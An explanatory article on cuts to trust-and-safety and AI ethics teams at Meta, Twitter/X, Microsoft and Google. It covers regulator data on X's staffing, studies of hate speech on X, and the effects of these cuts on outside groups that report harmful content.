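# Cuts to safety teams at technology companies and their effects on civil society oversight

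## What safety teams do and how outside groups depend on them

Safety teams at technology companies enforce rules against abuse on online platforms, review AI products for harmful effects, and study the dangers of the most capable AI models. Companies set up most of these teams voluntarily, and in most countries they can shrink or close them without anyone's permission. Since 2022 many of the largest companies have done so through layoffs, reorganisations and automation.

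The cuts also affect civil society monitors, the non-profits, academic groups, fact-checkers and unions that scrutinise companies from outside and are neither regulators nor contractors. Many of them had come to rely on safety staff to act on their warnings, answer their questions and take their side in internal arguments. People disagree about how much of this support the cuts destroyed and how much of it outsiders can rebuild for themselves.

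### Three kinds of team

Trust and safety teams write and enforce a platform's rules on abuse, fraud and harmful content. The name goes back to at least 1999, and the auction site eBay was among its early users, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation. The best-known job in the field is moderator. Blackwell writes that a typical commercial moderator reviews hundreds of posts, images and videos a day and decides each one in seconds, from memory, under complex rules that often change. Most trust and safety staff do other work, according to *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), which draws on interviews with 47 trust and safety workers. Some investigate fraud or answer police requests, and others draft the rules or build the tools moderators use.

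AI ethics teams, which many companies call responsible AI teams, review a company's AI products for bias, misuse and social harm before and after release. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, places this work "upstream" of trust and safety because it deals with the model and its training data, whereas trust and safety historically dealt with harm that users had already reported. A member of an AI ethics team might spend a day checking whether a hate-speech filter wrongly flags harmless posts in a minority dialect, and then ask the engineers for better training examples. The two fields overlap, and many of the jobs are similar.

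Frontier safety teams exist only at companies that build the most advanced AI models. They study severe risks, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. A researcher might give an unreleased model a series of hacking tasks on a sealed network, then tell the managers who decide on its release how far it got. Outsiders can seldom repeat such a test before the release because they do not yet have the model.

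### What the staffing totals include

The usual estimate is that "more than 100,000" people work in trust and safety worldwide. It comes from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, the field's membership body, whose *About Us* page gives no date or method for it. The association counts legal compliance, data analysis, tool building and machine learning as trust and safety work, alongside moderation.

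Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published the most-quoted total for a company's safety workforce. It reported around 30,000 people in 2018, about 15,000 of whom reviewed content (Facebook, 2018). By September 2021 the number had reached 40,000, which a spokesman said included outside contractors (Wagner, 2021). Contractors make up a large part of the total, since Meta (2022) said that its partner companies employed over 15,000 reviewers.

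After that, Meta's figure stayed the same. When the company began laying people off, a spokesperson declined to tell the public broadcaster KQED how many trust and safety jobs had been cut, but wrote that "over 40,000 people" still worked on safety and security. In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy for Canada gave the same 40,000 figure in testimony (openparliament.ca, 2024). Because the total didn't change through several rounds of layoffs, it is of little use for measuring them. Compared with the worldwide estimate, it would also mean that Meta alone employs up to two fifths of the profession, so the two totals probably cover different jobs. More reliable numbers are rare, though regulators have obtained actual staffing figures in a few cases.

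### Four ways to reduce a team

Within weeks of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, the company laid off nearly half its staff, including the entire human rights team, the accessibility team and the team working to reduce bias and harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *Musk Chaos Raises Serious Rights Concerns Over Twitter* (2022). The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reported that TikTok laid off trust and safety staff in July 2026, for the second year in a row.

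In a dissolution with reassignment, a company closes a team and moves its members or duties to other teams. The payroll may not shrink, but the team's budget disappears, its manager loses the standing to object to a launch, and outsiders often lose the only address they knew to write to.

Outsourcing moves the work to another firm, and the number of people doing it can rise. Facebook more than doubled its review teams in each of two successive years, mostly with people who worked full time for firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and Genpact. Facebook said in *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) that these partnerships let it grow quickly. A drawback is that the people who see the posts work for a different employer from the people who can change the rules.

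The newest way for companies to cut safety staff is to replace them with software. In June 2026, AI was already doing half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to use it to replace 90% of its review staff (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

Companies usually defend such cuts on one or more of four grounds:

- Cost: safety work brings in no revenue of its own, and a company under pressure has to save somewhere. Critics answer that the saving falls on users with the least protection elsewhere, an argument that the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, makes about South Asia in APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.
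- Duplication: several teams were doing the same reviews. To critics a second review is a safeguard, since it can catch what the first one missed.
- Better software: Meta says that its newer AI systems make fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Some of its own employees replied, in comments that Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays from the Guardian, that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English.
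- Safety staff inside product teams: people who sit with the engineers can change a feature before launch, when changes are cheap. The objection is that they then report to the manager whose launch they may need to delay.

### Why headcount misleads

Even an accurate staff count would leave out most of what matters about a safety team, including its authority. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described having "responsibility with limited autonomy". They answered for harm on the platform but often could not make the decisions that would prevent it. A company could hire a thousand more reviewers without changing that, and losing five policy specialists could leave nobody able to amend a rule.

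Where a company assigns its safety staff matters as much as how many it has. The clearest evidence comes from Meta's Trusted Partner programme, through which outside groups report dangerous content. *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review of the programme by Internews, an international media non-profit and itself a partner, drew on the experience of 24 partners. Partners in Ukraine had typically received an answer within 24 to 72 hours since the Russian invasion of 2022. Partners in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months for answers to similar reports during and after the Tigray war. When Internews asked how many people worked full time on the programme, Meta replied that "more than 50" worked on it across two departments, but didn't say how much of their time it took.

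Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told KQED that Twitter had too few staff even before Musk arrived and should probably have doubled its trust and safety teams. If she is right, using 2022 as a baseline makes the earlier staffing look better than it was. Headcount can also overstate the effect of cuts, since a smaller team with better tools may handle more reports than a larger one did.

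### What outsiders got from the teams

The most tangible benefit was an escalation channel, which let outside groups report urgent problems to staff who could act on them. By February 2023 Meta's programme had 465 member organisations covering 122 countries and received about 1,000 escalations a month. Partners, who were unpaid, used it to report death threats, hacked accounts, incitement and the impersonation of journalists. Some warnings were less formal. After Musk's takeover of Twitter, the Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks online hate, told Twitter staff about a 500% surge in the use of a racial slur. One of the institute's researchers told KQED that the staff had not noticed it.

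Outsiders also got data and explanations. Twitter's transparency reports, for example, showed that it had refused or narrowed more than half of the demands for account information it received in the second half of 2021, according to Context's *How Elon Musk's Twitter takeover could endanger vulnerable users*. Staff could explain things the reports did not cover, such as why a particular post stayed up. Long before the cuts, however, companies were inconsistent about providing data and explanations. Many of Internews's partners received form replies with no reasons, and Meta refused to tell Internews its average response time.

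The third benefit, and the hardest to see from outside, was an internal ally, an employee who understood a group's problem and could argue for a change in meetings the group could not attend. Human rights groups in India had been working with Twitter's moderators to update the platform's list of slurs, which missed much hate speech in the country's many languages, according to Truthout's *Global Coalition Calls for More Advertisers to Boycott Twitter*. The Turkish academic Yaman Akdeniz, a target of court-ordered takedown demands, told Context that Twitter had ignored many such orders and that this might change without a specialised human rights team. Activists from Arab countries told Middle East Eye that they had lost their contacts when Twitter dismissed that team.

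Outside groups that rely on an ally inside a company lose that ally when the person loses their job. One of Internews's partners had such a contact at Meta. After reading about layoffs there, the partner considered writing to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to beg him to keep the man on.

### One report from sending to removal

This example is invented, but its stages follow how Meta described its Trusted Partner channel to Internews in 2023. Eleven days before a local election, a photograph of a shopkeeper starts circulating on Facebook with the name of his street and a caption urging neighbours to "bring him flowers", which in that town means "beat him". Internews's partners described real posts of this kind, including one in which "kiss him" meant "kill him".

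A small non-profit can lose its ability to report posts to Meta when a staff member leaves, because Meta's reporting channel accepts emails only from addresses on an approved list. At the time of Internews's review, messages from any other address were lost without notice to the sender. If Meta has closed the team that works with partners, nobody updates the list, and the non-profit's reports continue to fail.

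If an outside group's email reaches the company, an escalations team that works around the clock ranks the report against others in the queue, based on known violence in the region, whether an election is near, and the type of rule at stake. When the team has too few people, the report waits. Internews once waited 232 days for an answer to a report of incitement and hate speech against LGBT people.

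Next, the team asks a native speaker to review the post. If the company has laid off its only speaker of the language, a colleague using a translation tool reads the post as an invitation to bring flowers and closes the report as harmless. A native speaker would treat the post as borderline, because it contains no open threat, and send it to the policy team that writes the rules. Without that team, a reviewer applies the rule literally and leaves the post up. One partner told Internews about reporting posts that falsely called a man a member of the Islamic State. Meta found no violation and removed the posts only after someone killed the man and the partner sent Meta a news report of his death.

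Once the teams agree, Meta removes the post. It may also disable a hashtag or alert other teams to a trend. Without those teams, copies of the post stay online. Meta then tells the non-profit what it did. Without that message, the non-profit does not know whether to warn the shopkeeper and has less reason to report the next post. Two of the partners Internews interviewed had stopped reporting because answers came late or not at all.

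At any of these stages, the non-profit might instead send a WhatsApp message to someone it knows at the company. Outside Ukraine, the partners who routinely did this had the best results, and personal contacts sometimes got a refusal reversed. A layoff can suddenly remove these contacts, while the official address keeps sending automatic receipts.

Delay can prolong the danger and also change which decision is right. In May 2023 a user posted a video of people in Haiti trying to break into a police cell that held a suspected gang member, with calls to lynch him. A partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, agreed that the video broke the rules, but held that after so long Meta should have left it up as newsworthy.

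The Board also asked Meta to assess how well the channel worked, and the results are the best evidence that it survived the layoffs. According to Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025), the share of cases resolved within five days rose from 69% in the second quarter of 2022 to 81% two years later. Over the same period the amount of reported content grew fourfold, to more than 49,200 items in a quarter, and the median response time fell slightly, to 0.87 days. Meta had already objected that Internews's partners were a small and unrepresentative sample, and they were indeed only about 5% of the total, drawn from Internews's own contacts. (Meta had declined to tell its other partners about the review.)

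The two accounts can be reconciled. A median of less than a day allows for very long waits in some cases, and in 2024 about one case in five took more than five days. One of Internews's partners had earlier reported a similar pattern, with most answers coming within five days and roughly 20% taking weeks or never coming. Meta's figures are therefore evidence against the claim that the whole channel had broken down, but they are a poor guide to the shopkeeper's case, which is likely to be among the slow ones because it involves a rare language and requires a policy decision.

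Laws in Europe now require companies to maintain part of this relationship. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess risks, report on their moderation and give researchers data. It also requires platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from trusted flaggers, which are designated expert bodies. EFF (2026) expects the trusted flagger rules, among others, to have influence beyond the EU. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and content harmful to children, under the supervision of the communications regulator Ofcom.

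## Twitter and X: cuts measured by a regulator

The first specific figures on Twitter's safety cuts came from eSafety, an Australian regulator that can legally compel online platforms to answer questions. In January 2024, it published the company's answers about staffing, response times and reinstated accounts. For more than a year after Elon Musk's takeover, the company, which he renamed X in July 2023, had given only estimates of its staff reductions, according to eSafety's accompanying announcement, *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

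### How eSafety obtained the figures

Australia's eSafety Commissioner enforces the Online Safety Act 2021. The government sets out what it expects platforms to do to keep users safe, and the Commissioner can issue a notice ordering a company to report on how it meets those expectations. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, a company that fails to comply faces civil penalties, and the Commissioner may publish a summary of the replies.

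When eSafety announced the notice, it said Australians had complained to it about online hate on Twitter more than on any other platform in the year to June 2023. Reports of serious abuse had also increased since the takeover, while Twitter's workforce had shrunk from 8,000 to 1,500.

The Commissioner issued the notice on 21 June 2023. It covered 24 January 2022 to 31 May 2023, a period that included months before and after the purchase. X received two extensions, but several of the answers it sent by the deadline were incorrect, irrelevant or significantly incomplete, and it filled some of the gaps only later. The regulator counted the late information in X's favour and sent it a formal notification of non-compliance. In a separate case about child sexual abuse material, the regulator had gone further and issued X a penalty of A$610,500. X did not pay and asked a court to review the decision.

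X supplied the figures itself, and it has made mistakes in such answers. After the regulator published a report on child sexual exploitation in October 2023, X corrected a reply about livestreamed abuse and said the original was due to "an inadvertent error". Still, a company has a stronger reason to be accurate when it answers a legal order than when its spokesperson answers a journalist.

### Which jobs disappeared

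The table gives X's worldwide figures from *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), eSafety's summary of X's replies. The row for all moderators is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
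| Moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All moderators | 2,720 | 2,356 | −13% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Most of Twitter's moderators were still working there seven months after the takeover. Before the takeover, 96% of moderators were contractors, and three quarters of all moderators worked in the Asia-Pacific region. Twitter halved the small group it employed directly but kept most of the contractors, so a user report made in May 2023 still had a good chance of reaching a moderator.

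The engineers' work is harder for users to see. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, software flags posts that may break the rules and sometimes acts on them without a human decision. When the number of flags jumps, or users successfully appeal more often than usual, engineers look for the fault and adjust the system. The software keeps running after most of those engineers have left, but the remaining ones may be slower to adjust it when people find new ways around it.

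Twitter cut its public policy staff, who deal with governments and outside organisations, from 15 to four in the Asia-Pacific region and from three to none in Australia, where it also lost its only trust and safety employee. For an Australian charity with an urgent problem, the loss of these local staff mattered more than the number of moderators worldwide.

The company's whole workforce shrank by about 81%, almost exactly the same proportion as the safety engineers and the policy staff, while the number of contract moderators fell by much less. The figures therefore fit a general cost cut that gave no special protection to safety engineering or outside relations, and they do not show that Musk singled out safety teams.

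The regulator's headline number, a 30% fall in all trust and safety staff, is difficult to interpret because the summary does not make clear whether the worldwide count includes moderators. The Asia-Pacific count must exclude most of them, since X reported 111 trust and safety staff and 2,053 moderators there. If the worldwide count includes moderators, the number of other trust and safety staff fell from 1,342 to 493, or by 63%. If it excludes them, the number of other staff fell by 30%.

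Some gaps existed before the cuts. X said it had no staff working solely on hateful conduct on either date, because a broader team handled it along with other kinds of toxic behaviour.

### What happened to outside advice

Twitter also disbanded its main formal body for outside advice, the Trust and Safety Council, in December 2022. The council had advised the company on moderation. On 28 October, just after the purchase, Musk had promised a new content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints". He said Twitter would make no major content decisions and reinstate no accounts until the new council met. Twitter announced a general amnesty for banned accounts on 25 November. X later told eSafety that it had not replaced the Trust and Safety Council with another advisory body of outside experts.

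X also had no trusted flagger scheme for hateful conduct. It is unclear whether Twitter had one before the takeover, so the absence may have nothing to do with the layoffs, but it is evidence that outside groups had little access in 2023.

The link between staff cuts and lost contact is clearer for Australia's First Nations organisations, which represent Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The regulator had found that young people from these communities were three times more likely than other young Australians to experience hate speech online. X said it had dealt with many First Nations organisations over the years but had not formally engaged with any between losing its Australian staff and May 2023. When asked how it learned from communities targeted by hate speech, X cited international discussions, including the EU's code of conduct on hate speech and a government consultation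 in Singapore. Such discussions can inform a general policy, but they are poorly suited to explaining what a new insult means in one Australian town.

### Slower replies to reports

After the takeover, Twitter's median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for posts and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. eSafety's announcement described the response time for direct messages as "up to 28 hours", but 28 hours is the median, so about half the responses took longer.

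The longer wait for direct messages mattered because Twitter relied on user reports to find hate in them. It used automated tools to detect hateful conduct in public posts but not in private messages. Over the 16 months, it identified just 18 hateful direct messages, all from user reports. It also had no tool designed to detect pile-ons, in which many accounts attack one person at once.

The share of reports X upheld changed much less than its speed in handling them. Twitter upheld 7,400 of about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct before the takeover (0.86%) and 6,200 of about 830,000 afterwards (0.75%), according to counts that eSafety presents as covering Australia. The regulator saw no significant difference between the two rates.

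But the second period was about two months shorter, so reports per day rose by almost a quarter, from roughly 3,100 to 3,800. Some of the delay may come from the extra reports rather than from having fewer staff.

A rate below 1% was very low even with the old workforce. Anyone can report anything, so perhaps most of the reports concerned posts that were rude or merely unpopular. Twitter may also have applied its rules too narrowly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X later sued, reported posts it considered hateful from accounts that paid for Twitter Blue, and said that Twitter failed to act on 99% of them. The group chose those posts itself, so its result doesn't give the error rate for all reports, but it does make it harder to attribute the low rate entirely to careless complaints.

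### Hate speech and fake accounts

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) measured how much hate speech users posted in English from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, a period that includes all of Musk's time as chief executive.

The researchers collected posts containing terms from a list of hateful words in five random five-minute windows each day. They then discarded sexually explicit posts and those with low toxicity scores from Perspective, a Google tool. To check this filter, they read 100 posts from before it was applied and 100 from after. They judged 44 of the unfiltered posts and 91 of the filtered ones clearly harmful. Most of the remaining mistakes were posts that condemned a slur or in which people used one about themselves.

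For comparison, the researchers collected posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell". Partway through the work, X cut off their data access under a policy change that also introduced a paid data interface. As a result, the 2023 comparison sample covers five minutes a day instead of 25, and the researchers reduced the 2022 sample to match.

Hateful posts rose from an estimated average of 2,179 a week before the purchase to 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%. Ordinary posts increased by only 8%, so extra activity accounts for little of the difference. The count peaked in one week of April 2023, when users reacted to a Bud Light beer advertisement featuring Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender social media personality. Without that week, the rise was still 44%. Posts with transphobic slurs had the largest percentage increase, from about 115 a week to 418. Racist posts rose from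 579 to 822 and homophobic posts from 1,310 to 1,737.

The weekly totals are far too low to be a count of all hate on the platform. The sample contained only about 3,000 hateful posts, nearly all of which used one of three slurs. According to figures eSafety quotes, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, found that the weekly average of antisemitic posts in English rose from 6,204 before the takeover to 12,762 after it. The two studies used different definitions and found different amounts of hate, but both found a large increase. Both cover only English, and more than two thirds of posts on X are in other languages.

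Before the purchase, Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". To test this, Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that behaved too much alike to be independent. One test linked accounts that used the same three hashtags in the same order, another linked those that reposted an unusual number of the same posts, and a third linked those that kept posting at the same times. Each test identified between 4,000 and 5,000 of the 3.1 million accounts in the sample. Posting did not change significantly in any of the three groups after the purchase.

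There were some signs that fake activity had increased. Randomly chosen accounts looked more like bots after the takeover, although the difference was not significant when the sample gave more weight to busy accounts. Tags promoting cryptocurrencies and shares, which spammers often use, had been declining before the purchase and rose after it. These methods are rough, and one of them flagged the National Basketball Association's official account. The results give good reason to doubt that Musk had defeated the bots by June 2023, but they are weaker evidence that the number of bots had grown.

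### Whether the staff cuts caused the rise

Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said it was "almost inevitable" that a platform would become more toxic if it cut safety staff and readmitted thousands of banned users. Hickey and colleagues call the smaller trust and safety team a "tempting explanation" but say they cannot measure the effect of any single decision.

The cuts to safety staff cannot have started the rise in hate speech, which began just before Musk took over, when those staff were still in their jobs. The researchers suggest that users expected him to relax moderation, because he had said he would. The cuts may still have helped to keep hate speech at the higher level for the next seven months.

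Twitter reinstated banned accounts at almost the same time as it made the layoffs. X told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts by the end of May 2023, including 194 suspended for hateful conduct. The regulator understands these to be Australian accounts. Media reports put the worldwide number at 62,000, including 75 accounts with more than a million followers each. X said it had assessed the risk of every reinstated account, but it did not monitor them more closely afterwards. A fully staffed Twitter could also have reinstated these accounts, so any hate they added resulted from Musk's policy and would probably have appeared without the layoffs.

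Other changes may have had the same effect. In April 2023 Twitter deleted the protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, which could have led moderators to remove fewer transphobic posts. The US midterm elections, held shortly after the purchase, may have provoked more abuse. Many users also left for rival networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky, so the people posting in 2023 differed somewhat from those posting in early 2022.

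The number of moderators fell by only 13%, and they upheld almost the same share of reports as before. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that hate spread because nobody was left to remove it. If the cuts did contribute, the likelier cause is the loss of four fifths of the engineers who kept the automatic detection up to date. Testing this would require a weekly record of how many hateful posts the software caught and missed, which outsiders don't have.

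### X's own measure of reach

X replied that its critics should have counted impressions, the number of times users view a post, because the harm of a hateful post depends largely on how many people see it. Under a policy it calls "freedom of speech, not reach", X leaves up some posts that break its rules, but labels them and shows them to fewer people.

X told eSafety that by July 2023 it had labelled more than 700,000 posts for hateful conduct, and that these received 81% fewer impressions than a "healthy" post. More than a third of the users deleted their post after learning of the restriction, and only 4% appealed. X had also published an estimate that toxic posts received a third as many impressions as other posts. When eSafety asked, X provided the 300 terms behind this estimate. The regulator confirmed that they were broadly associated with hateful conduct, which answers one suspicion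 about the estimate, that X had chosen harmless words to get a good result.

The 81% figure covers only the posts that X found and labelled, and a hateful post that X missed could spread as widely as any other. The figure is also an average per labelled post, so total exposure can rise if the number of posts grows enough, even when each post reaches fewer people.

Hickey and colleagues tried to test the claim. They had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes, which correlated fairly well with views in 2023 (0.61). Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70%. The paper's figures for ordinary posts are inconsistent. It reports a rise of 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly averages imply about 32%. Even the highest of these is less than half the increase for hateful posts.

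Hateful posts received fewer likes than ordinary posts both before and after the purchase. The averages were 2.4 and 9.3 likes before, and 2.7 and 10.0 after. This partly supports X, as one would expect such a gap if hateful posts reached fewer people. But hateful posts may also be less popular, and the new policy did not visibly widen the gap.

Likes are an imperfect measure of views, because people who enjoy hateful posts could have become more active without anyone else seeing more hate. X was in a much better position to find out whether more people were seeing hate, but it told the regulator that it had run no tests to reduce the risk of its recommendation system amplifying hateful conduct. It also said that it did not artificially amplify any account.

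### Fewer moderators since 2023

Most of the decline in moderator numbers came after the period the Australian regulator examined. The DSA requires X to publish its moderation staffing regularly. X reported 2,294 moderators in November 2023, close to the 2,356 it had given the regulator for May, so the two sets of figures probably count roughly the same people.

On 8 May 2024 (Agence Europe), the European Commission asked X why it had cut its moderators by almost 20% since the previous report and reduced the number of EU languages they covered (EUbusiness, *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*). The Commission later fined X over transparency failings, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan to correct them and give researchers data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

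Social Media Today found that the number of moderators had fallen to 1,352 in the report X released in October 2025, and to 1,059 in the next report, on the second half of 2025. The latter figure is 54% lower than in November 2023 and 61% lower than on the day before the takeover. The outlet describes these people as X's moderators for the EU, but X has said in its own reporting that its moderation teams work on reports from around the world.

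Few of X's moderators worked primarily in languages other than English. One of X's reports, which covers April to September and probably dates from 2024, lists 1,275 moderators, of whom 1,117 had English as their primary working language. Another 69 worked primarily in German, 67 in French, 15 in Spanish and one in Italian. Only one worked in Polish, as a secondary language. The Danish research centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati reviewed the transparency reports of the eight largest social media platforms and also found that the platforms gave unequal priority to the EU's languages (*Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation*, 2026).

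Between November 2023 and mid-2025, the number of moderators at X fell by about 41% while its EU audience fell by 20%, so having fewer users could justify only part of the cut. Better software is a stronger defence. X says its technology steadily reduces the need for people to report abuse, and that automated systems flag the vast majority of the accounts it suspends for promoting terrorism or child sexual exploitation. X still trains those systems partly on moderators' decisions and has people check each one before launch, so replacing all its moderators would remove part of what keeps the software accurate.

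Falling advertising revenue has also reduced X's capacity for safety work. X earned $710 million from advertising in the first half of 2026, compared with about $2.2 billion at Twitter in the first half of 2022, according to Social Media Today. In its EU risk assessment for the year to June 2025, X described its safety measures as "proportional to X's capacity" and said it gave special consideration to freedom of expression.

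X has recently been suspending fewer accounts for child sexual abuse material and for violent and hateful activity, but the reason is unclear. Earlier suspensions may have driven the worst offenders away, as Social Media Today suggests, or X may be finding fewer of them. Government orders are too rare to settle the question. In 2025, X received 15 orders under the EU's rules on terrorist content and removed three accounts and 12 posts in response, according to its *TERREG Report 2025*.

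Outside groups can test the reporting system, at least on a small scale. For *Flagged and Ignored*, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback reported posts that it said broke EU sanctions on Russian state media and influence operations. X removed only one and replied that the others did not violate EU law. Some posts from Doppelgänger, a sanctioned Russian influence operation, later disappeared even though X had said it would take no action. Seven of X's replies arrived within two minutes, which suggests that no person had read the reports. These sanctions complaints are not directly comparable with the hate reports of 2023, which took a median of 12 hours. But a company can evidently shorten its response time by automating refusals, so a faster median would be weak evidence to a regulator that anyone had considered the complaints.

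## Microsoft and Google: the closing of AI ethics teams

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and Google's Responsible Innovation team each had about 30 people at their largest, far fewer than worked in moderation at X. Microsoft closed its team in March 2023, and Google divided its team around January 2024. Both companies say the work continued in other departments. Much of what outsiders know about the two teams comes from employees who talked to journalists.

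### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

The Ethics and Society team helped Microsoft's designers and engineers foresee harm from the AI products they were building. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the main account of the closure, reports that the team was largest in 2020, with roughly 30 staff, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 a reorganisation reduced it to about seven, and most of the others moved elsewhere in Microsoft.

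John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the change to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company's products could do to society. Montgomery refused, but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. About five months later, on 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

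Microsoft had already reassigned most of its AI ethics team when it broke the team up. The layoff that made headlines affected only the last seven or so members, whose jobs were among 10,000 that Microsoft cut across the company.

Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, both in product teams and in its central Office of Responsible AI. It also told CNN that "hundreds of people" worked on these issues, some in new dedicated teams (Duffy, 2023, *‘It’s an especially bad time’*). In its statement, Microsoft did not specify how many worked on them full time, so the number is hard to compare with a team of 30 specialists.

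### Writing rules and changing products

The Office of Responsible AI, which survived the layoffs, writes the rules for Microsoft's AI work. A former member of Ethics and Society told Platformer that people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The Ethics and Society team showed them how to apply the principles and made rules where none existed. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine the harm a product might do.

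A memo the team wrote in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text descriptions, shows how it turned a central rule, such as one to treat artists fairly, into specific proposals for a product. The team tested the product and found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. It warned that this could hurt artists' income and Microsoft's reputation. It proposed blocking the names of living artists in prompts and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name.

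Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal before it launched the tool in a handful of countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both statements may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes. The team had no power to make the product's managers accept its proposals.

Montgomery planned to put more of this work inside the product teams, an idea that also came up in OpenAI's reorganisations. Such moves usually raise concerns about a loss of independence. These concerns were especially strong at Microsoft because Montgomery had justified the plan by citing pressure to release products faster.

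### Google's Ethical AI team and Jigsaw

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Platformer and many others say she was fired. Google said that it had accepted her resignation and that the paper did not meet its standards for publication. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents out of the company.

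Google then put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*. It also promised to double its AI ethics team, but a year later it was giving few details, Tech Brew reported in *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Tulsee Doshi, who worked on responsible AI at Google, told Tech Brew that closer cooperation between teams would help the company produce model cards more automatically. These are short documents that describe a model's uses, limits and test results. Mitchell and Gebru had helped devise the format.

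Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, disinformation and censorship, lost staff in 2023, when Google was cutting 12,000 jobs across the company. Google said it had hired for a different economic reality than the one it now faced. Jigsaw had helped develop Perspective, the toxicity filter that Hickey and colleagues used to measure hate speech on X, so cuts at Jigsaw could also affect outside monitors.

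### The Responsible Innovation team and the weapons pledge

Google's Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. It had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to Best of AI's *Google splits up its responsible AI team*. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that the team was part of the Office of Compliance and Integrity.

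Around January 2024, Google's responsible innovation team, RESIN, lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* calls her departure sudden. Google moved about 90% of the staff to its trust and safety department and left the rest in compliance. Nobody lost their job, but employees said they did not know how future reviews would work, according to HyScaler's *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring*. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said the move brought the team to the centre of trust and safety work that was already part of product reviews, and would help expand it.

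Google declined to give details of the new arrangement, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviews now covered more products or had become less strict.

A year later Google loosened the principles themselves. It had written them in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the American privacy group EPIC. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that a passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue" had covered weapons. The passage also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

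Google removed these promises on 4 February 2025. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) reports that the new text commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" that respect international law and human rights, among other things. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI lab Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership, as Fortune's *Google’s AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) reported, and said that democracies should lead.

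Outsiders could check Google's old pledge against a published contract, because any contract to build a weapon would have broken it. To check whether human oversight is "appropriate", they need information that usually only Google and its customer have.

### How the companies organise the work in 2026

Microsoft still combines central rules with staff in product groups, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). "Responsible AI champions" in those groups help colleagues apply the rules, much as the Ethics and Society team did. The Office of Responsible AI advises on sensitive uses, such as systems that affect access to health care or could cause serious injury. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI features and products.

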